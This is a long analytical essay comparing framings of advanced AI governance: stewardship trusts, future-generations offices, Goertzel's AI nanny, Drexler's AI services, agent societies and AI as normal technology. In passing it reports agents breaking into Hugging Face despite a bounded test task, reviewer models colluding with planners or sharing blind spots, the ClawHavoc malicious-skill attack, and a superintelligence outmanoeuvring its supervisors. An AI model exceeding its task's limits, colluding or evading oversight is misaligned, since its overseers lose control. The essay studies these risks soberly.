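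The trust's independence is less clear. Under the original design, a supermajority of stockholders could amend its powers, which led one critic to write *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Shortly before the October filing, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trustees elect their own successors and that the trust agreement was still secret. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the people the trust is supposed to watch make up a large part of the group that can overrule it.

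The intended beneficiaries cannot enforce the arrangement either. Delaware law lets only stockholders with a large enough holding sue directors for neglecting the public benefit. Lawyers who advised on the trust wrote in 2023 that the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders could enforce it. A stockholder would therefore have to sue on behalf of people in 2100, perhaps to demand a decision that lowers the value of the shares.

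### Offices for future generations

Public bodies have a better claim to act for everyone, and several parliaments have created an office to speak for people not yet born.

| Office | Active | Main powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Demand information from the government, comment on bills and ask for time to do so | Parliament appointed no successor and abolished the office in 2010 |
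| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2011 | Investigate complaints, take part in court cases and call for a halt to environmental damage | Parliament merged the office into the general ombudsman's and reduced its powers |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Since 2016 | Advise public bodies, review their work and make recommendations | Still active, without a veto |

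The Israeli and Hungarian offices could delay or obstruct other people's plans, and neither lasted long. The Welsh office, which still exists, can only persuade. Its first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019, though it also cited the cost. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because future people have no votes, so a government loses little by abolishing an office that represents them when it becomes inconvenient.

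An ordinary civil service is harder to abolish. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, treat stewardship as one of a bureaucracy's two purposes, alongside carrying out the law. Courts wait for cases and legislators think about the next election, so permanent officials do much of the long-term planning. Schmitz and Bryson attribute the resulting stability partly to moral diversity among officials, because people with different consciences notice different problems, and some question an instruction or report wrongdoing.

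AI could weaken this protection while making the civil service more efficient. If a ministry replaces a thousand varied officials with one supplier's system, it can carry out a new policy quickly, but it has fewer people who might resist an extreme one. The ministry also comes to depend on a company that might go bankrupt or lose interest in the product. Schmitz and Bryson would therefore use AI only where named people remain answerable and can check its work, and it damages neither of the service's purposes.

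### An AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel went much further in a 2012 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, where he asked whether humanity should build a global "AI nanny" to delay the singularity until people understand it better. The nanny would be smarter than people but not overwhelmingly so, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots.

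Goertzel's proposed AI would have built-in goals. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel offered this as an option worth studying and did not claim to be sure of it.

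The nanny would solve a problem that MIRI's treaty cannot, because it could detect and stop a secret project without relying on governments to cooperate for decades. However, its builders would first need to solve much of the alignment problem, which is what the nanny is supposed to give people time to do. The nanny would also surpass people in intelligence much as people surpass apes, and Russell fears a gap of that kind. Although its mandate has a time limit, power would never return to people.

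Later proposals would give AI less control. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described a "gatekeeper", a superintelligence built only to prevent the creation of another one and to interfere as little as possible otherwise. In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability to work on aligning stronger systems. The plan would delegate research to AI and leave government to people. But if nobody could check the research, people would in effect be trusting the automated researcher to choose the goals of its successors.

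### What can wait for a superintelligence

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that alignment is not the only problem that matters. Many people who expect superintelligence think it is, because an aligned superintelligence could deal with all the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They estimate that the research work AI can do is growing about 25-fold each year, while the work human researchers can do is growing about 4%, so the total would grow much faster once AI could do as much as humans.

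To show what this would do to politics, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Technology can speed up this much, but people still need to sleep, argue and learn, and parliaments still have fixed calendars.

Under these conditions, people can safely leave a problem to an aligned superintelligence if the problem becomes urgent only after such a system exists and the best solutions are still available then. A puzzle in basic physics would qualify, as would a disease that threatens nobody before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse identify two kinds of problem that do not qualify.

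Some problems arrive too early for advice from a superintelligence to help. An AI system far from superintelligent might help someone make a biological weapon, and a small group might use early systems to take over a country.

For other problems, the chance to act is temporary. Rival companies and countries might agree today to share power after very capable AI arrives, because none of them knows who will be ahead. Once one of them is ahead, it would have much less reason to agree. A reform that takes ten years also has to start ten years before anyone needs it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, build AI tools that help people make decisions, and start designing law for digital beings and for property in space.

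By their argument, even someone certain that alignment would succeed has reason to prepare. The argument depends on the transition being fast, because a slower one would leave more time for reform and for correcting mistakes. Acting early is also risky, because legislators who write property law for asteroids today know little about who will use them, and the first owners would resist any later change. A temporary rule with a fixed review date would carry less of this risk than a permanent one.

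### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

All these proposals revive an old argument for guardianship, rule by a small group who know best. Plato made it for philosophers, and Jonas wondered whether a well-meaning elite might impose necessary sacrifices better than a democracy could. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the standard reply in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), which is that guardians would need exceptional knowledge and virtue, and no group has shown that it has both. Expertise also can't settle the most important questions. An engineer can estimate the chance that a reactor will fail, but how much risk people should accept in return for cheap power is a moral question.

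A superintelligence complicates this reply because it might have the knowledge that human guardians lack. Rost uses this possibility to test whether Dahl's objection depends on human weakness. Part of it does, since an aligned machine might understand both reactors and people's attitudes to risk better than any government. But Dahl also valued self-government because people develop their judgment by using it, and even a perfect guardian would take away that opportunity.

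The philosopher David Estlund's objection applies even to a ruler with no weaknesses. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines telling an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat, but this does not give the doctor the right to padlock the patient's fridge. To have authority over people, the expert also needs a justification they could reasonably accept.

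Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argues that an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives do better at what they already have reason to do. A sailor who wants to reach port may have good reason to obey a navigator without understanding the calculations. Raz's account could justify giving an AI narrow tasks whose results people can check. It gives much weaker support to a steward for the next thousand years, because nobody alive today will see whether it succeeds.

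Rost's test of non-domination is based on the philosopher Philip Pettit's objection that people with a kind master are still unfree. The objection applies to a benevolent company as much as to a benevolent AI nanny. Pettit's remedy is to give people the ability to challenge those in power and an equal share in controlling them. A steward who accepts such control dominates less but can also do less against the wishes of the living, including when they are using up what later generations will need.

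### Self-appointed guardians

These philosophers ask whether anyone could qualify as a guardian. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine *Noema*, objects to how the present candidates took on the role. He argues that the leaders of AI companies have made themselves "humanity's reluctant guardians" by putting a hypothetical catastrophe at the centre of public debate. The role conveniently requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions by a few people. Each company can also justify going faster by pointing to a rival that might be less careful. He writes that this focus draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose movements software times and directs.

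O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from OpenAI. In November 2023 the board of its nonprofit parent, whose duty was to humanity and not to investors, dismissed Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who removed him were gone. The board had full legal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. This is a serious warning for anyone who relies on Anthropic's trust, which also has the legal power to replace directors and depends on staff who could walk out. The episode is weaker evidence for his conclusion that the affair was only about profit, since employees may have acted from loyalty or distrust of a board that explained itself badly.

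Anthropic's filing closely fits his description. KSL reports that it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but nobody outside the company chose them for that role.

However, a warning can be useful to the person who gives it and still be true. Many people who fear superintelligence also have no AI company to promote. MIRI wants governments to stop the companies, and the Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public support a condition for going ahead. O'Sullivan also proposes requiring proof of safety before release and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. He is close to the people he criticises on these points, and disagrees with them mainly about who should decide and which harms should take priority.

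He would give the decision to the public. He argues that citizens can judge whether the police should use crime-prediction software without knowing how engineers train it, just as they debate transport policy without understanding engines. He suggests citizens' assemblies with real authority over contentious uses of AI, and public or cooperative ownership of important computing resources. This would answer Estlund and Pettit better than a company trust does. But an assembly of living citizens can neglect the future as easily as a parliament can.

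Researchers in Japan tried one way round this in 2015, when they asked some groups of residents in the town of Yahaba to plan as if they were living in 2060. Those groups tended to choose more ambitious, longer-term projects than groups speaking for the present. Imagining the future falls well short of representing it, but the method costs little and leaves the decision with people whom others can question.

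### Taking the mandate back

Defenders of stewardship can accept most of these objections if people can dismiss the steward. A revocable mandate would expire on a fixed date unless a separate body renewed it, and that body would need its own sources of information and a replacement ready to take over. Anthropic's trustees meet only the first part of this standard, because they serve one-year terms but elect their own successors.

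Deciding who may dismiss the steward is a further problem. A steward that stockholders can dismiss has a reason to please them, and one that voters can dismiss has a reason to favour the living over the unborn. If nobody can dismiss it, the future depends entirely on the original choice of steward.

A right to revoke can also lose its value while remaining in force. Suppose a steward has begun to do harm. Every ten years it comes up for renewal, with a 50% chance that people will notice the harm and remove the steward. It has a one in eight chance of surviving three renewals, and will almost certainly be removed eventually. But if growing dependence on the steward halves the chance of removal each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, it has about a one in three chance of surviving three renewals and a 29% chance of never being removed. Such a decline is plausible with an AI steward because,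 as Rost notes, a superintelligence would understand its supervisors much better than they understood it.

The most lasting danger is that a steward locks in one group's values. A steward appointed in 1800 to protect civilisation might well have protected slavery and kept women from voting. Human stewards die, and their successors bring different views. Goertzel's AI nanny would be built not to change its goals. That would make it more predictable, but it would also preserve its designers' mistakes for up to 200 years. A related danger is that the people who control AI use it to seize power, but values can be locked in even when nobody has bad intentions.

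Paternalism is harder to notice because the people affected may be comfortable. The nanny must avoid actions that most people would oppose if they knew about them, but the nanny itself decides what they would oppose. Parents make similar guesses for small children, and Jonas thought their responsibility should end when the child grows up. People under the care of a superintelligence might never catch up with it, so it might always have a reason to overrule them. A steward could reduce this problem by protecting later generations' ability to choose instead of choosing for them. For example, it would prevent extinction but leave people free to decide how to live.

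Delegation can also become irreversible without anyone deciding that it should. If an AI system ran a country's electricity, hospitals and courts for 30 years, the officials who once did that work would have retired, and nobody would have trained replacements. Parliament could still vote to switch the system off, but people would die if it did. A government could guard against this by keeping enough trained staff to run these services without the system, and by suspending it for a few weeks every year to check that they can. The exercise would be expensive, and it would cost more each time the system took on new work, so ministers would face constant pressure to cancel it.

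## What if advanced AI is a set of services or a society rather than one mind?

People who hold the services-and-society framing expect advanced AI to consist of many systems and institutions working together. They doubt that it will be a single machine with a single set of goals, like Goertzel's AI nanny or the superintelligence that MIRI wants to ban. They therefore ask less about one machine's goals and more about how the systems and institutions divide the work and check one another.

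### Research without a self-improving machine

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed thinking of AI systems as services in his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that early writers imagined advanced AI as an agent pursuing goals because people were their only model of intelligence. By 2018 there were real AI systems to examine, which came out of research and development and performed tasks with limited time and resources.

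His example is a translation program, which turns one string of characters into another. More knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives would improve its translations, so it could become superintelligent at translation without having any plans for the world.

In a report with the same title, Drexler (2019) called the end point Comprehensive AI Services. Like "general" in "artificial general intelligence", "comprehensive" refers to the range of tasks covered. The services can together cover any task because one of them develops new services.

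Research is also a collection of tasks, so it can speed up without any machine that improves itself. Suppose one system proposes changes to a training method, a second writes the code, a third runs the experiments and a fourth looks for mistakes. Engineers use the best change to train a better model, then build new versions of all four systems on it, and the next round goes faster. In his talk, Drexler pointed out that programs could already design some neural networks better than people could. OpenAI's recent figures, which estimate how many separate research tasks the agents finish, fit his description.

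Good's feedback loop therefore does not require one ultraintelligent machine. The growth equation is the same whether the ability is in one system or spread over thousands, so Drexler's argument gives no reason to expect a slower intelligence explosion. Spreading the ability over many systems does give people more places to intervene, because they can inspect what passes from one system to the next.

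In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay, Drexler put the idea more strongly: "Artificial intelligence is a resource, not a thing." He distinguishes learning from competence, since people call a child intelligent for what she can learn and an expert intelligent for what she can do. An AI system can be competent without still learning, because developers can train a model, freeze it and run thousands of copies that never change. He also thinks that the example of evolved animals misleads people about machines, because evolution selected animals for preserving themselves, whereas developers select models for doing tasks well.

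Drexler accepts that a system with unlimited goals would probably seek resources and resist being switched off, as Bostrom feared, but he denies that a very capable system needs such goals. If a system's assignment has a deadline and a budget, using more resources counts against the system. This is reassuring only if the system also respects limits that nobody wrote into the assignment. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so even though their task, completing a test, was bounded.

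For large projects, Drexler would organise AI the way institutions organise people. Competing models would draft plans, and other models would criticise them. People would choose a plan, specialised systems would carry out parts of it with fixed budgets and limited authority, and other systems would monitor the results. A military commander, for example, could ask for several plans that trade off the effect on the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion, and pick one.

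Developers have since changed how they build services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, criticises it for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that companies train once and then adapt to many jobs. The report left the impression that developers would train a new model for each task. In practice, the planner, the critic and the monitor may all be the same model with different instructions, which would make them much less useful as checks on one another.

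### Were earlier intelligence explosions social?

The society version comes from *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay for *Science* by a sociologist, a design theorist and a Google researcher. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of thinking together, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe could help run the economy by keeping grain accounts, without understanding how that economy worked.

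Language models learn from the written record of all this, so Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to be social too. They picture intelligence growing the way a city does, with billions of people working with many more AI agents, and agents copying themselves to divide up a hard problem and then merging the results.

Their newest evidence comes from the long chains of working that reasoning models write out before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models built from the same bases. Another AI model counted signs of conversation in the working, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint and disagreements. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's working was about 35 percentage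 points more likely than its chat counterpart's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain changes of viewpoint. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's working included an objection that a molecule was not benzene, while the chat model's working contained no corrections and led to a wrong answer.

The team then tested whether conversation causes better answers. In a smaller model, they found an internal feature that activates on expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They had the model solve puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

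In a third experiment, they trained a small model and rewarded it only for correct answers and a tidy format. Even so, it began to produce text that questioned and contradicted its earlier statements. Models first trained on example dialogues also learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 training steps, the dialogue group solved about 38% of the puzzles and the monologue group 28%.

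Much of this could be explained more simply as a single reasoner checking its work. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results far more often, and a careful person working alone will write "wait" and start again. When Kim and colleagues strengthened other, randomly chosen conversational features, accuracy rose only about four points more than when they strengthened non-conversational ones, so conversation in general explains little of the doubling. The causal tests also used small models, mostly on arithmetic puzzles, yet the *Science* essay presents conversation as the cause of leading models' advantage.

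The written working also may not match what the model actually computes, and *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that it often doesn't. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) reports the objection that many of the tests behind this evidence expect the text to mention every influence on the answer, and that the written working does much better by other criteria. This dispute matters mainly for the counts of voices and viewpoints, since the puzzle scores don't depend on it.

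Even on a generous reading, all these voices belong to one model working for one user, and they have no separate interests or power to refuse. The experiments are fairly good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but weak evidence that the world's AI will be a society.

The network scientist Petter Holme admires Evans's work but doubts the larger argument. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (Holme, 2026), he points out that groups can make people stupider as well as smarter. Science, for instance, seems to gain less from each additional investment as it grows. If the two effects now roughly cancel out, adding more agents would achieve little.

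The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research goes further than Evans and colleagues. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports his view that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies and religions can do things no individual can. He sees AI as a way to extend relationships between people. He argues that engineers who separate AI from people make it dangerous, because it loses the feedback that would keep it stable, and also make it less useful. He cites Japanese factories after the Second World War, where managers told line workers about the wider production process and the workers used this information to improve their own steps.

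Weyl's comparison is only partly comforting. States and companies have fought wars and run slave plantations, and people outside them often had no defence. But these institutions depended on soldiers and workers who could desert or strike, a restraint that a company staffed by AI agents would lack.

### How groups of agents fail

If advanced AI is a group, it can fail in ways that no single member causes. One is collusion, such as when a critic cooperates with the planner it is supposed to check. In his later essay, Drexler calls for components with opposing roles, different training and limited communication, which would make collusion hard. However, a company saves money by using one model for every role, and its agents work faster if they can communicate freely.

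Copies can also fail together without colluding, like the safeguards in Rost's study that all depend on people's ability to judge a superintelligence. Suppose ten reviewers examine a piece of software, and each misses a serious fault one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all ten miss it once in ten billion cases. If they are identical copies that make the same mistakes, all ten miss it one time in ten, as often as a single reviewer would.

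Real reviewers make some mistakes in common and others independently. Suppose that each still misses one fault in ten overall, but that one fault in a hundred is of a kind none of them can detect, perhaps because they were trained on the same data, and that their other mistakes are independent.

| Reviewers | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, with a 1% shared blind spot | All miss it, if identical |
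|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

When the reviewers share a blind spot, three do nearly as well as ten, and a thousand would do no better than ten. A company would gain more from adding one reviewer with a different blind spot, such as a person or a model from another developer.

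Letting the reviewers discuss the case may not help. In experiments in *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), AI models debated one another. In one arrangement, they kept 88% of their original accuracy, but a score for how well the evidence supported their reasoning fell by 43%. With majority voting, that support almost disappeared. Someone who checked only the final answers would have missed most of this decline.

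Failures can also cascade from one agent to the next. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs reacted to one another's sales. Shared tools can spread faults among AI agents too. Agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source program, gain new abilities by installing add-ons called skills from a public registry. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that an attack known as ClawHavoc involved 1,184 malicious skills. Any agent that installs such a skill can go wrong, however well its developer trained it.

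Finally, groups of agents may fight each other on behalf of rival companies or countries. Drexler hopes that abundance will make this less tempting. Suppose a country would have 500 times its present resources if it shared the gains from AI equally with a rival, 900 times if it raced and won, and no gain if it raced and lost. A government that values every doubling of resources equally would race only if its chance of winning were above 91% (the logarithm of 500 divided by the logarithm of 900). One that values every extra unit of resources equally would race if its chance were above 56%. But a government that fears attack may race even if its chance of winning is much lower. Drexler accepts this, and wants countries to develop ways to verify one another's intentions and to build defences that make attacks pointless.

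### Courts, roles and deposits for agents

Developers commonly align a model by having people rate its answers and training it to give answers that people would rate highly. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of interacting agents. They propose "institutional alignment", which relies on roles and rules more than on each agent's character. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury may do, whoever fills those positions. Similarly, an agent would have a role protocol that sets out its powers and duties.

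They also want AI systems to check other AI systems, much as branches of government check each other. A labour department's AI could test a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI could examine the risk assessments that another branch of government uses. They argue that human officials with spreadsheets have little hope of catching AI trading systems that collude.

However, human institutions don't rely on rules alone. Most judges take the role seriously, and a corrupt one risks prison and disgrace. Bryson's doubt about punishing machines applies here, so institutional alignment seems more likely to work as a supplement to training models well than as a replacement for it.

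Ruan offers a much more concrete design for agents that meet on the open internet. He borrows from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that any lasting society must do four things. Ruan divides each of these into four institutions, for a total of sixteen. He then checks whether each institution in the OpenClaw ecosystem has the necessary infrastructure, actively does its job, coordinates with the others, and rests on stated values. OpenClaw passed 12 of the 64 checks.

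| What a society must do | Examples of Ruan's institutions | Checks passed, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain and manage resources | Quality tests for skills, shared technical standards | 5 |
| Set and pursue common goals | A constitution that machines can read, a body that handles incidents | 3 |
| Hold its members together | Membership rules, graded penalties, a court of appeal | 3 |
| Preserve its values | Training for new agents, monitoring for drift from human values | 1 |

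Nine of the 12 passes were for infrastructure, three were for working mechanisms, and none were for coordination or stated values. Ruan compares the result to a city with police but no courts. When Moltbook, a social network for agents, exposed 1.5 million of their access keys, those affected had nowhere to appeal.

Under his design, an agent that published a malicious skill would already have a permanent identity, and its owner would already have put down a deposit. Penalties would rise from a warning to slower service, suspension, loss of the deposit and expulsion. Programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, could collect the deposit without waiting for a state court. The owner could appeal to a panel that includes human overseers, and the panel's decisions would guide later cases. Other software would monitor changes in how agents behave, but humans would have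 to be involved in any revision of the values themselves.

Ruan would start with the constitution and the membership rules, then add monitoring and certification. He warns that building only part of the design could be worse than building none of it. For example, membership rules without a court would let the system exclude agents without giving their owners a way to object.

His most convincing finding is about incentives: dozens of independent teams have built wallets, payment systems and job markets for agents, all of which can earn money, but he found nobody building institutions to preserve human values. The number sixteen is less secure, since Ruan admits that the framework is a way of organising the problem and that another social theory would produce a different list. The zero for coordination also partly reflects his decision to count only formal, publicly documented mechanisms.

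Deposits have limits too. A rich owner can put down a large deposit for a badly trained agent, and seizing the deposit does not undo a theft of passwords. Powerful companies might also gain control of the institutions. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, so one company now controls the place where many of these agents meet. Ruan suggests voting systems that limit the power of wealth, but notes that people have already used fake identities to get around one such system.

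The agents may not yet form much of a society. Moltbook had about 770,000 registered agents, but only about 12% were active during a three-week study, and 93% of comments received no reply. Ruan sees this as an advantage because rules are easier to introduce before habits and business interests become established.

### Would buyers settle for services?

Many customers would rather have one autonomous agent than a set of services whose work they must approve. An investor, for example, would like to tell a system to make money and not have to supervise it. OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, already has an estimated two million monthly users. In war, a commander who stops to compare plans proposed by AI services may lose to an enemy whose system decides at once. A single model trained on a whole job may also do it better than separate services that pass work to one another.

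Drexler replies that many services, including self-driving cars, are agents, but he doubts that agents with open-ended goals are needed. He argues that leaders rarely want to give up power to a system that guesses what they want, and that strategy usually unfolds slowly enough for them to make the choices themselves. In his 2019 report, he also predicted that self-modifying agents would become easier to build but less useful, because superintelligent services would already exist.

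Critics answer that somebody would use those services to build such an agent almost immediately, leaving little time to prepare. They also argue that very powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weaker services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single strong agent. Drexler's reply works best for large organisations with a lot to lose. It works less well for criminals or a losing army, and his report lists helping bad actors among the risks of AI services.

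### Could people be outcompeted by a society of machines?

A society of machines could leave people as powerless as one superintelligence would. The history Evans and colleagues tell supports this worry, because gorillas lost out to human societies, not to one clever person. This could happen without any machine planning it. If firms whose agents wait for human approval lose customers to firms whose agents don't, firms will drop the approval step one by one.

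Evans and colleagues answer that people will remain in the loop and fill many of the roles, but they also expect there to be trillions of agents eventually. Even one trillion would mean 125 agents for every person alive. If everyone spent eight hours a day supervising, each agent would get less than four minutes of attention a day. People could check samples and settle disputes, but other AI systems would have to do most of the checking, and they would share blind spots with the agents they check.

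Evans and colleagues also warn that expecting a single giant mind leads governments to try to prevent a technology that may never exist. Some measures meant to prevent such a mind would also be useful against a society of agents. A trillion agents would need enormous numbers of chips, which inspectors could count much as they would under MIRI's treaty. The EU's compute threshold is less suited to this danger. It measures the compute used to train one model, so a company could run a million connected copies of a model just below the threshold without crossing it.

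## What if AI is an ordinary technology that spreads slowly?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people will remain in control of it. People who expect one superintelligence and people who expect a trillion agents usually think instead that society will change about as fast as AI improves.

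Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they thought it would not show what they were arguing against. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education, treats the choice of the word "normal" as a rhetorical move.

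### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into stages that run at different speeds. Jotwell, a website where law professors review scholarship, illustrates them with legal work. Training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

Each stage has its own obstacles. Researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, which led them to neglect neural networks for decades. Products must be reliable as well as capable. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Organisations also have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their buildings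 around many small motors, which took decades.

AI must also learn some things from use. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill.

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that AI needs so much practice only because it learns inefficiently, and that this could improve, since human teenagers learn to drive in months. That is a fair point about learning, but the public also needs proof that a car is safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so however quickly its cars learned to drive, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to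 show with 95% confidence that they do at least as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known figures are that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference show that this would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that AI made each hour of use about 25% more productive. If the same gain reached every working hour over 20 years, it would add about 1.1% a year to productivity, a rate governments have plenty of experience with. Over two years, it would add nearly 12% a year, which no government has experienced.

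But the hours people spend using a technology can understate its effects. The AI Futures Project notes that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one session.

### Power and the work of control

The second part of the essay replaces intelligence with power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. AI is another such tool, so an AI system should be compared with people who use AI. On this view, Russell's gorilla comparison is wrong to compare intelligence rather than power, and institutions should watch what an AI system has permission to do.

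Security engineers already follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor would add audits before release and monitoring afterwards, and have people step in when something looks wrong. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without checking them or the company would lose to a less careful rival. They think this kind of control is possible even if nobody solves alignment.

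The AI Futures Project accepts such controls for systems of roughly human ability. For more capable systems, it compares them to choosing a good password when the attacker is a national intelligence service. It also doubts that companies will grant permissions carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, but in July 2025 the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot Grok to millions of users, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler".

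If machines do more of the work and people keep control, supervision becomes a large part of employment. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that most tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. They compare this to the industrial revolution, when machines took over most physical labour and people moved to other work. They use radiology to warn against expecting sudden unemployment. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades, though apparently not because radiologists are better than AI at any particular skill. Narayanan suggests in his slides that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

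They also made a testable prediction. They doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Huge amounts of calculation help in chess, but they think chance limits forecasting so much that good human teams are already close to the best accuracy possible.

### Is intelligence what the economy lacks?

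In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama similarly argues that intelligence is not the "binding constraint" on economic growth, meaning the shortage that holds it back. A machine might design a better mousetrap, but somebody has to obtain the materials, build it, watch it fail and try again.

Politics is another obstacle. An engineer at an AI company told an audience that AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everybody already knows what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want higher bills, water workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers don't want the street dug up, and armed gangs sell water at extortionate prices. He says a superintelligence could understand these obstacles but not overcome them.

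The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports research that partly supports him. American firms still turn ideas into growth about as well as they used to, and the returns to research have not fallen. Growth has slowed because of trends that affect all firms, so even many more new ideas might not restore it.

Economists are less sure that the limit will last. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay from the National Bureau of Economic Research, considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will push American growth above the 2% a year it has averaged for 150 years. It expects "weak links", the tasks machines do not speed up, to slow the acceleration. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Robots could remove some weak links, though, and good simulations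 already reduce the number of prototypes an engineer must build. Fukuyama's argument is most convincing about the water gangs, but it also shows why living standards need not rise dramatically after an intelligence explosion.

### Resilience or non-proliferation?

This framing emphasizes accidents, misuse and the kinds of social damage that earlier technologies also caused. Narayanan wrote on one of his slides, "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". He and Kapoor expect inequality, worse working conditions, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. They leave out military AI, which is a large omission because much of the talk about an AI race concerns weapons.

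Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the risk is zero. An asteroid impact was speculative in this sense in early 2025, when astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before better measurements all but ruled it out. The AI Futures Project replies that many people dismissed COVID-19 in the same way in early 2020, and that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. It also points out that nobody has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust, a risk Narayanan and Kapoor do take seriously.

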